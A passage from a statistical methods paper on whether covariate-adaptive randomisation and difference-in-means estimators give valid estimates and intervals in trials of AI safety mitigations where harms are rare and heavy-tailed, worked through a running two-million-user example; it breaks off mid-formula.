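# Randomised trials of AI safety mitigations with rare, extreme harms: are covariate-adaptive assignment and robust difference-in-means valid?

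## The trial, the harm score and what counts as a valid estimate

Developers of chatbots and other AI systems can test a safety mitigation with a randomised trial. A mitigation is a change to a deployed system that the developer hopes will reduce harm, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests or retraining that alters how a model responds to people in distress. The developer randomly assigns some users to get the mitigation and the rest (the control arm) to keep the old system, then compares the harm in the two groups.

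A mitigation's effect is hard to estimate because almost all users come to no harm, and among the few who do, one or two extreme cases can account for more harm than all the others combined. Covariate-adaptive assignment uses what the developer already knows about users, such as their prior risk, to keep the trial arms similar when assigning them. Robust estimators give extreme outcomes less weight when comparing the arms. Both methods come from medicine and economics, and it isn't obvious whether their estimates and margins of error are still valid when one user in ten thousand suffers harm and the worst cases are hundreds of times worse than the typical one.

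*Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Athey, Bickel and colleagues, 2021) describes online experiments on a similar scale, with millions or tens of millions of users. The outcomes, such as time and money spent, have extremely thick tails, and the effects are tiny compared with the spread of the outcomes. Harm scores pose much the same problem, except that more of them are zero.

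### Two million users, 150 harmful events

Suppose a developer assigns 1,000,000 users to each arm and should expect 100 harm events in the control arm, at most one per user. Each user's harm score is zero if no harm occurred during the trial, and otherwise a number for the harm's severity. So about 999,900 control users score zero.

Severity follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1. The probability that an event exceeds severity x is x to the power −1.5, where 1.5 is the tail index. About three of the 100 control events should exceed severity 10. The expected number above severity 100 is only 0.1, so about one control arm in ten would contain such an event. A smaller index means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite when the index is below 2, and the mean is also infinite when it is below 1.

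An index of 1.5 therefore gives a finite mean of 3 and an infinite variance. The example caps severity at 1,000, so anything worse scores 1,000. The mean is then 2.94 and the mean square is 123.5. Raising the cap to 1,000,000 raises the mean only to 3.00 but the mean square to about 4,000. With the cap at 1,000, one event in a thousand has a severity above 100, and these events account for 8% of expected harm but 78% of the mean square.

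The mitigation halves the number of events but does not change their severity. Expected harm therefore falls by about 147 severity points per million users, from 294 to 147.

Most events occur in a high-risk stratum, a group of users who share baseline characteristics that the developer uses in assignment. This stratum contains 5% of users and 80% of events. Among control users, it has 80 events in 50,000 users, compared with 20 in the other 950,000, so its event rate is 76 times as high.

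In Version B, the mitigation has all the effects above but also causes an expected 0.5 events of severity 1,000 per million users. For example, a safety classifier might usually help but very occasionally cut someone off in the middle of an emergency. These rare events add an expected 500 points, so Version B raises total harm by about 353 points per million users. In about 61% of trials, no such event will occur in the mitigation arm, and the data will look just like data from the harmless version.

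The example assumes a rate of one event per 10,000 users, or 0.01%. The published figures are for warning signs, which are more common than harms, so a rate below them seems about right for harm that actually happens. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) puts possible signs of psychosis or mania at around 0.07% of weekly users, and explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent at around 0.15%. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot conversations can disempower users, found severe potential for distorting a user's sense of reality in 0.076% of conversations.

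The example also assumes that the scores are accurate, which is optimistic. OpenAI points out that when conditions are this rare, even a very good detector may flag more false cases than real ones. A detector that wrongly flags one unharmed user in 10,000 would add about 100 false events to each arm, so if a mitigation halved the true events from 100 to 50, the measured count would fall only from 200 to 150.

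The harm score also depends on who decides that one harm counts as 1,000 and another as 1. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, note that many incident repositories record only ordered grades such as minor, moderate and severe, because precise numbers are unavailable or unreliable. They use the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates 1,498 incidents on ten kinds of harm, each by three pathways (direct, indirect and inferred). Grades are enough to rank harms, but averaging them requires someone to decide how many minor harms add up to a severe one. In Version B, that decision determines the sign of the effect, because the mitigation does net harm if the created events weigh more than about 294 points each and net good if they weigh less.

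### Potential outcomes and the standard error

Each user has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the harm score with the mitigation, and Y(0), the harm score without it. The developer sees only one of them. A user who would suffer harm of severity 40 under the old system and none under the new one has an effect of −40. Nearly all other users have zero for both outcomes. The mean harm effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0), which is −0.000147 per user (−147 points per million users) in the main version and +0.000353 per user (+353 points per million) in Version B. The example assumes that one user's assignment does not change another user's harm, and that harm to third parties counts in the score of the user whose conversation led to it.

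The obvious estimator is the difference in means: the average score in the mitigation arm minus the average score in the control arm. Its standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and its own long-run average, if the developer could run the trial over and over. Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan (2025), in *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments*, give the variance as

Var[Y(1)] / n₁ + Var[Y(0)] / n₀,

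where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of users in the two arms. In the control arm the variance of a single score is very nearly the event rate times the mean square of severity, 0.0001 × 123.5 = 0.01235, and in the mitigation arm it is half that. With a million users per arm the standard error comes to 136 points per million users.

So the effect is only slightly larger than one standard error. The usual 95% interval, the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. If every quantity in the trial equalled its expected value, the interval would run from −414 to +120. Athey and colleagues discuss a hypothetical advertising experiment, from earlier work by Lewis and Rao, that needs 1.4 million customers for an 80% chance of detecting a worthwhile effect. By the same calculation, which assumes the normal approximation holds, the harm trial needs about 13.5 million users.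 The standard error of 136 is the true value, calculated from a severity distribution that the developer doesn't know. The developer has to estimate the standard error from about 150 non-zero scores.

The theory has two versions, which differ in what they treat as random. In the super-population view, the enrolled users are a random draw from a larger pool, and the target is the average effect in that pool. In the design-based view, the enrolled users and their potential outcomes are fixed, only the assignment is random, and the target is the average effect among those enrolled. Bai and colleagues show that methods from the super-population view usually also work in the design-based view, at worst with confidence intervals that are somewhat too wide.

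But the two targets can be far apart when harms are rare. Under Version B, a trial of two million users includes on average one person whom the mitigation would push into a severity-1,000 event, but 37% of trials include none. In those trials, the mitigation is good on average for the enrolled users but bad for the pool that the developer is about to release it to, and the effect on the pool is what matters for the release decision.

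### Three things "valid" can mean

Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, list the properties that a statistician wants from an estimator. Three of them are demands that people make when they ask whether an estimate is valid:

- **Convergence.** As the trial grows, the estimate should close in on the quantity wanted, here −147 points per million users, or +353 in Version B.
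- **An honest standard error.** The estimated standard error should match the real spread of the estimates, which is 136 points in the main version. If the software typically reported 80, an estimate of −147 would look much more solid than it is.
- **Coverage at the sample size in hand.** If the developer could repeat this trial 1,000 times, with this many users and this few events, at least 950 of the 95% intervals should contain the true effect.

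We can't say whether an estimator converges to the right value until we define the quantity it should estimate. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) distinguishes the estimand (the real-world quantity the trial aims to estimate), the estimator (the method) and the estimate (the resulting number), and calls for defining the estimand first. This includes deciding in advance how to handle people who stop or switch treatment during the trial. In the running example, every user counts in the assigned arm for the whole trial, including users who quit.

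A method can meet one requirement for a valid estimate and fail another. It can have an accurate standard error and full coverage for a quantity that nobody asked about. It can also converge on the right quantity while its intervals miss far too often at any trial size the developer can afford. Unbiasedness means that estimates average out to the truth over repeated trials, but the developer runs only one trial, so it doesn't ensure that the developer's estimate is close to the truth. In Version B, the difference in means is unbiased, but its estimates centre on −147 in the 61% of trials with no created event and on about +1,120 in the rest.

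A valid interval can still be too wide to help the developer decide what to do, for example if it runs from −414 to +120.

### Mean, count or threshold

For a decision about severe harm, the developer should usually estimate the mean harm effect, because multiplying it by the number of users gives the total harm that a release would cause or prevent. Health economists had already reached this position on hospital costs, which also have many zeros and a long right tail. In *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs*, Mihaylova, Briggs and colleagues (2010) observe that medical statisticians traditionally handled such data with rank-based methods, while policy makers needed the population mean. They also note that comparing means on a transformed scale, such as a log scale, does not directly inform the comparison on the original scale. *The Economic Costs of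 Childhood Disability*, a literature review, makes the same point about budgets and recommends also reporting the median to show what a typical patient costs.

The mean is hard to measure, so other targets look attractive. Below, we apply several of them to the running example.

| Expected per million users | Control | Mitigation | Mitigation, Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm events | 100 | 50 | 50.5 |
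| Events above severity 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Events above severity 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Total severity points | 294 | 147 | 647 |

The count of events is far easier to estimate. A fall from 100 to 50 is about four standard errors, while the same mitigation's effect on the mean was about one. A count is the better target when the harms are all much alike, or when the developer has good independent reason to believe that the mitigation doesn't change severity, because halving the count then halves the total. The count itself can't show that severity is unchanged, since it also falls by half in Version B.

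As a compromise, the developer could count only events above a severity threshold, but in Version B the result depends on the threshold. Above severity 10, the mitigation seems to cut events by a third. Above severity 100, it multiplies them by more than five. The higher threshold gives the correct sign, but leaves very few events to compare, with only 0.55 expected with the mitigation and 0.10 without it.

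Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, explains why we learn little about how bad an event was from knowing only that it passed a threshold K. The paper compares K times the chance of exceeding it with the expected harm from all events above K. Under thin tails, the two agree as K grows. Under a power law with tail index a, the expected harm is larger by a factor that tends to a/(a − 1), which is 3 when a is 1.5. In the running example, where severity is capped, events above severity 10 average 28. Taleb compares a yes-or-no definition of disaster to health insurance that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness.

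The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and co-authors think Taleb takes this too far. They called the choice between better probability estimates and awareness of systemic risk a false dichotomy. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply from Taleb's side, challenged them to show that better threshold probabilities bring real benefits to decision makers, though it accepted that such probabilities suit elections and sports. The disagreement is narrower for a mitigation trial, because a developer can report both threshold crossings and harm, as long as nobody reads a fall in crossings as a fall in harm.

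Sometimes the quantity that matters is the probability that harm exceeds a threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces a law that defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Legal duties depend on that threshold, so a developer asking about those duties wants to know the probability of exceeding it. But that probability isn't enough to rank two mitigations by how much harm they prevent.

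Researchers in other fields have changed the target to get a more stable estimate. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) takes logarithms of the number of power outages in large events, because heavy tails make raw averages too variable to be useful. The resulting measure tracks the tail index, which is useful for monitoring a power grid, but it does not give total outages. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that an interpretable target may be impossible to estimate precisely, and that replacing it with one that can be may make the result harder to interpret.

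### What each kind of evidence can settle

Mathematical theory can cover a whole class of outcome distributions at once, so it is well suited to studying convergence and standard errors. It is usually less useful for coverage at a given trial size, because most theorems describe a limit. Bai and colleagues state the standard result that coverage of the Wald interval tends to 95% as the trial grows, provided that squared outcomes have a finite mean. Outcomes in this trial meet that condition only because severity is capped at 1,000. We can't tell from the condition how many users the trial needs for coverage to be close to 95%.

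Some newer theory covers heavy-tailed outcomes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment effect estimation under covariate-adaptive randomization with heavy-tailed outcomes*, drop the finite-variance requirement and assume instead that treatment shifts every quantile of the outcome by the same amount. Chen, Kiesel and Woody (2026), in *Studentized inference in randomized experiments when a few units dominate the outcome*, keep the ordinary difference in means and work out how its confidence interval behaves when a few users account for a share of the variation that doesn't shrink as the trial grows.

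Simulation can check all three requirements, including coverage with exactly a million users per arm, because whoever writes the simulation knows the true effect. But it checks them only for the scenarios simulated. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from one medical statistics journal and found that 97 generated data from a parametric model, 69 of them with parameter values not based on real data. So it matters a good deal whether anyone has simulated outcomes that are 99.99% zeros.

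Re-analyses of real trials have realistic tails, but the true effect is unknown, and two methods that disagree may both be wrong. Researchers can get around this by treating a real dataset as the whole population and drawing from it repeatedly, but the tail then ends at the worst case in that dataset. If no created event occurred in a Version B trial, for example, none will occur in any sample drawn from it.

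Evidence from deployed AI systems shows how rare the harms are, how heavy their tail is, and whether real mitigations only remove events or sometimes create new ones, as in Version B. The other evidence depends on these inputs, but they do not themselves test an estimator.

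## Theory: what balanced assignment guarantees, and how little it helps with rare harms

Balanced assignment keeps the difference in means valid under mild conditions, but it barely changes the margin of error when harm is as rare as in the running example. Both facts follow from one variance formula, which has a separate term for any imbalance the assignment scheme leaves between the arms.

### Four ways to assign users

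Simple randomisation assigns each user to an arm by a fair coin flip. In the running example, 100,000 of the two million users are high-risk. The number of them assigned to the mitigation arm averages 50,000, with a standard deviation of 158.

Stratified permuted blocks prevent nearly all of that variation. For each stratum, the developer shuffles a block of, say, four slots, two for each arm. Each new user takes the next slot in their stratum's block, and when the block runs out, a new one begins. Within a stratum, the number of users in each arm never differs by more than two.

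Efron's biased coin also assigns users within each stratum, but without blocks. Wang, Susukida and colleagues describe the rule in *Model-Robust Inference for Clinical Trials that Improve Precision by Stratified Randomization* (2019). If the arms have equal numbers in the new user's stratum, the user is equally likely to join either. If one arm has fewer users, the new user joins it with probability λ, which the developer sets above one half in advance. Zhao and Hu give a typical range for λ of 0.75 to 0.95 in *Discretization in covariate-adaptive randomization* (2026).

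Both methods need a separate tally for every combination of characteristics, so ten two-level factors require 1,024 tallies. Minimisation needs only one tally per level of each factor, for a total of 20. According to *Fast Power Evaluation under Biased-Coin Minimization* (2026), minimisation is particularly common when full stratification would leave some strata thinly populated and some blocks incomplete.

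Suppose the developer balances on prior risk and on device. For each level of these two factors, the software keeps a tally of the number of mitigation users minus the number of control users. When a user arrives, it adds the two tallies for that user's levels. If the sum is positive, it favours control, and if the sum is negative, it favours mitigation. If the sum is zero, it assigns the user by a fair coin flip. In Pocock and Simon's version, the user joins the favoured arm with probability λ. In this short sequence, every user happens to join the favoured arm.

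| User | Prior risk | Device | Tallies before assignment | Favoured arm | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Web | high 0, web 0 | Neither | Mitigation (fair coin) |
| 2 | High | Phone | high +1, phone 0 | Control | Control |
| 3 | Low | Web | low 0, web +1 | Control | Control |
| 4 | Low | Phone | low −1, phone −1 | Mitigation | Mitigation |

All four tallies are now zero, so the arms match on risk and on device. But each of the four combinations of risk and device has a user in only one arm. If user 5 is another high-risk web user, the tallies favour neither arm, and a fair coin might put a second such user in the mitigation arm. Efron's coin, run separately within that combination, would have made control more likely.

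### What balance removes from the variance

Bugni, Canay and Shaikh (2017), in *Inference under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization*, worked out how the difference in means behaves after assignment by strata. They assume that:

- squared outcomes have a finite mean;
- assignment depends only on users' strata and on chance;
- the target share of treated users is the same in every stratum;
- the actual shares settle at that target as the trial grows.

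The difference in means then converges to the mean effect, and its distribution becomes approximately normal. Harm scores meet the first condition only because severity is capped.

For two equal arms and n users in total, their variance formula becomes

n × variance ≈ W + H + A.

**W** measures how much harm scores vary among users in the same stratum. It equals twice the sum of the average within-stratum variances of Y(1) and Y(0).

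**H** is the variance of the effect across strata. If the mitigation helps high-risk users more, the estimate depends on how many of them happened to enrol.

**A** is the leftover imbalance, the average over strata of b(s) × [m₁(s) + m₀(s)]². Here m₁(s) and m₀(s) are the amounts by which the stratum's average Y(1) and Y(0) exceed the averages for all users. The factor b(s) measures how much the arms' sizes still fluctuate within the stratum. It is 1 for simple randomisation, 0 for permuted blocks and Efron's coin, and 1/3 for Wei's urn design, in which the coin's bias grows with the imbalance.

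Balance therefore removes A but doesn't change W or H. Bai and colleagues explain A as the bias in one particular assignment. If the mitigation arm happens to get too many high-risk users, that trial's comparison is biased against the mitigation. This bias averages to zero over all possible assignments, so the estimator is unbiased, but individual estimates vary more.

### Why 76-fold differences in risk explain so little

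In the control arm, high-risk users average about 4,700 severity points per million and everyone else averages 62. If severity, once an event happens, has the same distribution in both strata, the variance between strata is about 0.00000102, compared with a total variance of 0.01235 for a single harm score. Stratum differences therefore explain about 0.008% of the variance. The three parts of the estimate's variance, in squared points per million users, are as follows.

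| Part | Simple randomisation | Stratified blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within strata (W) | about 18,500 | about 18,500 |
| Variation of the effect across strata (H) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Leftover imbalance (A) | 1.2 | 0 |

Perfect balance cuts the variance by about 0.006% and takes roughly 0.004 points off a standard error of 136.

The reason is that even high-risk users almost never suffer harm. For the event indicator, which is 1 if a user suffers harm and 0 otherwise, the share of variance that strata explain is roughly the average prior risk of the people who end up harmed, minus the overall rate. Four fifths of those people came from a stratum with a risk of 0.16%, and the rest from one with a risk of 0.002%. Their average prior risk was therefore 0.13%, and subtracting the overall rate of 0.01% gives 0.12%. Even if every event had occurred in the high-risk stratum, strata would explain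 only 0.19% of the variance. For strata to explain half the variance, the people harmed would have needed an average risk of about 50% when they enrolled.

The strata explain even less of the variance once events are weighted by severity, because they don't predict which events will be extreme. The squared mean of severity is 7% of its mean square, so the share explained falls from 0.12% to 0.008%. With the cap at 1,000,000, it would fall to about 0.0003%.

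Under simple randomisation, a typical chance imbalance of 158 too many high-risk users in one arm changes the expected difference in event counts by about 0.4. The actual difference varies by about 12 events even when the arms are balanced, because who suffers harm is random.

In ordinary medical trials, the gain in precision can be large. Wang and colleagues re-analysed three trials of treatments for substance use, each with 500 to 700 patients, and found that stratified randomisation and covariate adjustment together reduced the variance by 1% to 36%. Their outcomes included whether a patient's urine was free of opioids at the end of the study, which is much easier to predict than an event that affects one user in 10,000.

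### The ordinary standard error and its correction

The usual software calculates the standard error as if coin tosses had decided every assignment, so it includes A at full size. Stratified blocks remove A, so this standard error is too large. It is conservative, meaning that the 95% Wald interval covers the true effect at least 95% of the time in large trials, and usually more. If strata explained half the variance in both arms and the effect were the same in every stratum, the interval would cover the true effect 99.4% of the time. Bugni and colleagues found in simulations that tests could lose a lot of power because of this.

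Many trialists don't correct for balanced assignment. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 65 published trials, of which 41 used covariate-adaptive assignment and only 14 adjusted for the balancing variables in their main analysis. For harm scores, omitting the correction makes almost no difference. Bugni and colleagues show that the ordinary test is exact if the strata don't predict outcomes at all, and rare harms come close to that case despite the 76-fold difference in rates.

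A bigger source of conservatism arises if the developer only wants the effect on the enrolled users. Bai and colleagues' formula for this effect subtracts a term for how much the effect differs between individuals. If the mitigation prevents half the events and leaves the others unchanged, the subtraction lowers the true standard error from 136 to 124, but the developer can't estimate the term directly because they can't observe individual effects. For the effect on the pool of future users, 136 is still the right figure.

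The correction for balance is to compare like with like. The stratified estimator takes the difference in means within each stratum and weights it by the stratum's share of users:

estimate = Σ [n(s)/n] × [mean score with mitigation in s − mean score in control in s].

An arm with too many high-risk users no longer distorts the result, because each stratum has the same weight in both arms. The large-sample variance is (W + H)/n. Bugni, Canay and Shaikh developed this approach in *Inference under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization with Multiple Treatments* (2018). In *Inference on Average Treatment Effect under Minimization and Other Covariate-Adaptive Randomization Methods* (2020), Ye, Yi and Shao then proved that this variance formula holds under simple randomisation, permuted blocks, biased coins, urn designs and minimisation, a property called universal applicability. A developer who assigned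 users by coin toss can therefore stratify in the analysis and get the same large-sample precision as one who balanced the arms from the start.

Ye and colleagues simulated minimisation with 100 or 500 patients and found that the stratified estimator's 95% intervals contained the true value between 94% and 96% of the time. The simulated outcomes were normally distributed, so this is weak evidence about harm scores. *The RobinCar Family* (Bannick, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes free R packages with variance estimators matched to the assignment scheme, including minimisation.

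The guarantee doesn't extend to trials in which earlier outcomes influence later assignments, such as when a developer sends more traffic to whichever arm looks safer so far.

### Minimisation

Bugni and colleagues left minimisation out of their theorem because it makes the strata depend on one another. In the four-user sequence, once a high-risk web user had joined the mitigation arm, the next high-risk user was more likely to join control, even though that person used a phone. A surplus in one combination therefore tends to come with a deficit in neighbouring combinations. The tallies stay close to zero, but the imbalances within combinations can still grow with the square root of the number of users, as they do when a coin toss assigns each user.

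Minimisation can make these hidden imbalances larger than coin tosses would. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *An Improved Minimization Method*, simulated two independent factors, each with two equally common levels. They tracked a contrast that, in the running example's terms, sets high-risk web and low-risk phone users against the other two combinations. The contrast varied more under minimisation than under simple randomisation when λ was 0.75 or less, but it varied less when λ was 0.8 or more.

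This inflation can make the ordinary standard error too small. Zhang (2026), in *Covariate-Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials without Inflated Variances*, notes that the inflated variance has no known closed form, so the test is hard to correct directly. Zhai and Hu (2026), in *Strong Simultaneous Inference for Restricted Mean Survival Time Processes in Multi-Arm Trials*, proved for survival times that minimisation's extra variance term vanishes when the balancing factors' effects are additive, so the problem arises only if the factors interact. In a harm trial, they would interact if, for instance, phone use raised the risk only for people already at high risk. Zhai and Hu's stratified estimator removes the term whether or not the factors interact.

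Balancing a continuous score can cause similar trouble. Zhao and Hu prove that balance within discrete strata never inflates the variance of any other feature. But balancing the running total of a normally distributed score can inflate the variance of another function of that score by 57%. The coin's bias depends only on the direction of the imbalance, while users with extreme scores can greatly change the size of the imbalance. With one score, the worst possible inflation depends on how much the score's absolute value varies. Balancing an exponentially distributed risk score could double the variance. Zhao and Hu generally recommend dividing continuous scores into categories before balancing.

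For rare harms, this inflation affects only a very small part of the variance. If minimisation doubled the leftover-imbalance term in the running example, the total variance would rise by about 0.006%.

Arms of unequal size cause a more serious problem, and developers may well want them, for example to try a new mitigation on a small share of traffic first. Fang and Ma (2026), in *A General (Non-Markovian) Framework for Covariate Adaptive Randomization*, simulated minimisation with unequal target shares and found that the imbalance within each stratum grew in proportion to the number of users. The arms then differ in composition however large the trial is, so the plain difference in means can be biased. Tao and Zhang saw the same shift at ratios of 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, in trials of up to 12,800 people.

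The shift also violates the assumption in Ye and colleagues' proof that the treated share in every stratum approaches the target. The stratified estimator still compares similar users, but the developer should calculate its variance from the actual number of users in each arm and stratum, not from the target share.

New assignment rules avoid both problems. In Tao and Zhang's version, the software finds the factor level with the largest imbalance before the next user arrives. If that user belongs to the level, a biased coin favours the arm that reduces the imbalance. Otherwise, the user gets the mitigation with the target probability. The variance of the imbalance in any other feature then never exceeds its value under simple randomisation, but balance is slightly looser than under ordinary minimisation. With 800 people and equal arms, the number treated at one factor level had a standard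 deviation around half of 0.76, against 0.50 for ordinary minimisation and 9.86 for coin tosses. Zhang's rule instead reduces the coin's bias for a given imbalance as the trial grows, which also prevents the shift and the inflation.

### What stratifying still buys

Stratified assignment limits chance imbalances in small groups. Suppose 40 users in the trial have already had a severe incident. If a coin toss assigns each user, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 is about one in twelve. Assigning these users in blocks of four keeps the split within two users of equal, which helps avoid later disputes about whether the arms were comparable.

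A second benefit is a planned estimate for the high-risk stratum. The mitigation lowers expected harm in this stratum by about 2,350 points per million users, with a standard error of about 2,430. The effect is about 0.97 standard errors, compared with 1.08 for the whole trial, so the 100,000 high-risk users alone give nearly as strong a signal as all two million.

That suggests enrolling more high-risk users. If the developer draws on a large enough user base, the most precise trial of two million has about 31% high-risk users instead of 5%. The stratified estimator then weights each stratum by its share of the user base, not its share of the trial. The standard error falls from 136 to about 87, which would otherwise take nearly five million users. Prior risk is useful here because it predicts where events will occur, whereas balancing the arms on it brings no comparable gain in precision.

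Oversampling can make harm harder to detect under Version B, in which the mitigation itself causes rare extreme events. If those events happen only to low-risk users, the trial includes fewer of the people who could experience them. The chance of seeing at least one such event drops from 39% to 30%, and any that does occur counts for about 1.4 times as much in the estimate.

A developer might also want to give the mitigation to a larger share of high-risk users, for ethical reasons. Bai and colleagues warn that the plain difference in means is then generally inconsistent, meaning it converges on the wrong value. Suppose 80% of high-risk users and 50% of the others get the mitigation. The mitigation arm should see about 72 events per million users and the control arm about 54. Because most of the high-risk users are in the mitigation arm, the mitigation appears to raise harm by a third when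 it actually halves it. The stratified estimator recovers the correct fall of 50 events per million.

### Too many strata for 150 events

The standard theorems assume that the number of strata is fixed and that every stratum grows without limit, but strata in real trials can be very small. Tao and Zhang redesigned an HIV trial with 1,156 patients, using four factors that make 64 combinations. One combination had about two patients, and within it neither minimisation nor their new method balanced the arms noticeably better than coin tosses.

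An AI developer has many more users, but events are still scarce. Suppose the developer crosses language, age band and a few other traits to make 200 equally large strata. That gives 400 arm-by-stratum cells of about 5,000 users each. Even if the risk were the same in every cell, about 69% of the cells would contain none of the 150 events. If some strata carried more risk than others, even more cells would have no events.

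The usual rules of thumb don't catch this because they are based on the number of users rather than events. Ye and colleagues recommend at least ten users per cell. Yu, Zhu and Liu (2024), in *Sharp variance estimator and causal bootstrap in stratified randomized experiments*, need at least two to calculate a variance. A cell of 5,000 users meets both minimums, but if all 5,000 scores are zero, the sample variance is also zero. A stratum with no events in either arm therefore gets an estimated effect of zero with a standard error of zero. Yet zero events among 5,000 users is compatible with a true rate of up to about 600 per million, six times the control average.

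The overall standard error is less affected. Cells that contain events have large variances, and with thousands of users per cell, the weighted total is close to the unstratified figure. But the standard error still depends on the same 150 scores, and a few extreme ones can make both it and the normal approximation behind the interval unreliable.

Matched pairs are the finest form of stratification, with one user per arm in each stratum. To estimate the precision gained, Bai and colleagues group similar pairs in twos, multiply the two pairs' total outcomes, and average the products. In the running example, a product is non-zero only when both pairs in a group contain an event. In about 87% of trials, no group would meet that condition, so the method would detect no gain.

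Minimisation avoids sparse strata during assignment, but sparse strata return if the analyst uses the stratified estimator on every combination of factors. Ye and colleagues leave how to combine small strata to future research. For rare harms, it is safer to define a few strata by predicted risk before the trial. With the two strata of the running example, the four cells should contain 80, 40, 20 and 10 events.

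## Theory: how a few extreme users break the usual standard error

The Wald interval relies on a normal approximation, which can fail when one user accounts for a large share of the variation in harm scores. In a typical trial like the running example, the user with the highest harm score accounts for about a third of that variation. When the arms are the same size, the interval often still works, because an extreme score widens it as well as shifting the estimate. It can fail badly when the extreme harm does not appear in the data, as in most Version B trials, or when one arm is much smaller than the other.

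### The condition behind the normal approximation

Take the harm scores that all N users would have under the old system, and suppose that n of these users land in the control arm. Li and Ding (2016), in *General forms of finite population central limit theorems*, state when the average score in that arm becomes normally distributed as the trial grows. The condition is

m / [v × min(n, N − n)] → 0,

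where v is the variance of the scores and m is the largest squared distance between any one score and the average. With equal arms, the left side is twice the worst-affected user's share of the total squared deviation, so that share has to vanish. Statisticians call this negligibility, and a dominant user is one whose share doesn't vanish. Under the same condition, the ratio of the estimated variance to the true variance tends to 1.

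The two million users in the running example include about 200 who would be harmed under the old system. The median severity of the worst case among them is about 44, and a case of that size makes up roughly 36% of the total squared harm. Without the cap on severity, this share would not shrink in larger trials, because the worst case tends to be more severe when there are more users. With the cap, it eventually shrinks, but the trial would need about 8 billion users to keep a single event of severity 1,000 below 1% of the total squared harm.

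Counts of events don't have this problem, since each of the 200 potential events contributes only 0.5% of the variation. Li and Ding note that such a count approaches a normal distribution whenever its variance grows without limit. Here the number of potential events in the control arm averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the normal approximation is good.

### Consistency needs less than a valid interval

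The difference in means can converge on the right value even when severity has infinite variance. A lemma in *Inference under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization with Multiple Treatments* shows that arm averages converge under covariate-adaptive assignment if outcomes have a finite mean. However, Ma, Tu and Liu (2020) assume finite variance to show that the estimate is approximately normal in *Regression analysis for covariate-adaptive randomization*.

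Uncapped severity with a tail index of 1.5 meets the first requirement but not the second. The estimate still converges on the true effect, which is −150 points per million users without the cap, but its typical error shrinks with the cube root of the number of users instead of the square root. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many users instead of four. The true standard error is infinite at every trial size, although the software always prints a finite one.

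### Student's t when the variance is infinite

Whether a Wald interval covers the true effect depends on one ratio, the studentised statistic:

T = (estimate − true effect) / estimated standard error.

The interval covers the true effect when T lies between −1.96 and 1.96. T can stay in that range even when the variance is infinite, because an extreme score enters both the numerator and the denominator. If a single score x is much larger than all the others in a sample, the sum of the scores and the square root of the sum of squares are both about x, so their ratio is about 1 however large x is.

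Logan, Mallows and colleagues (1973) found in *Limit Distributions of Self-Normalized Sums* that this ratio still settles to a fixed distribution in large samples when the observations are independent and have power-law tails with an index below 2. The distribution's shape depends on the tail index and on how heavy the right tail is compared with the left. The ratio determines Student's t exactly, as Shao and Wang (2013) explain in *Self-normalized limit theorems*, so the result also applies to the t statistic.

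Logan and colleagues also conjectured when the limit is normal. Giné, Götze and Mason proved the difficult half of the conjecture in *When is the Student t-statistic asymptotically standard normal?* (1997). They showed that the t statistic becomes standard normal only if suitably rescaled sums of the observations do too. For independent draws from one distribution, the rescaled sums become normal exactly when the largest observation becomes negligible relative to the square root of the sum of squares. A finite variance is enough for this, and so is a tail index of exactly 2. With an index of 1.5, the t statistic does not become normal however many users enrol.

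These results are about limits, and the capped example does have a normal limit. Shao and Wang's survey includes an error bound with explicit constants, which can be applied to the running example. It limits the largest gap between the true distribution of the ratio and the normal one, a gap that can't exceed 1. For two million users the bound is about 9, and it drops below 1 only at around 18 billion users. Such bounds are very pessimistic, so the real gap is certainly much smaller, but this one guarantees nothing useful at any trial size a developer could reach.

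Giné and colleagues also give an example in which t has no limit. Most of their observations equal a small negative number, and very rare, enormous positive values bring the mean to zero. At certain sample sizes, the expected number of the largest relevant values is a constant c, and the sample contains none of them with probability e^(−c). The total then falls far below its expected value of zero, the shortfall can't be detected from the data, and t tends to minus infinity as the samples grow. Version B has the same structure with c = 0.5, so 61% of its trials have no created event.

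This can't happen if the observations are symmetric around zero, because the t-statistic then stays within bounds whatever the tails. Harm scores are far from symmetric, but a trial with two equal arms is symmetric in another way, because swapping the arms gives an equally likely assignment.

### The limit law for a randomised trial

Chen and colleagues derive the distribution of T in a trial with dominant users. They assume complete randomisation, in which the developer fixes the number of users who get the mitigation and every group of that size is equally likely to be chosen. Their analysis is design-based, so the target is the mean effect among the enrolled users. Their theorem also covers a regression-adjusted estimator, as long as no user's baseline covariates are too unusual. With heavy-tailed outcomes, adjustment barely changes coverage, because baseline covariates explain very little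 of the variation in outcomes.

Let π be the share of users who get the mitigation. For each dominant user k, let aₖ be the amount by which that user's harm score with the mitigation exceeds the average, and bₖ the same amount without it, both divided by the square root of the total squared deviation. Let Aₖ be 1 if the user gets the mitigation and 0 otherwise. As the trial grows, each Aₖ behaves like an independent coin toss with probability π, and T approaches U / √V, where

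U = Σ (Aₖ − π) × [aₖ/π + bₖ/(1 − π)] + a normal term,

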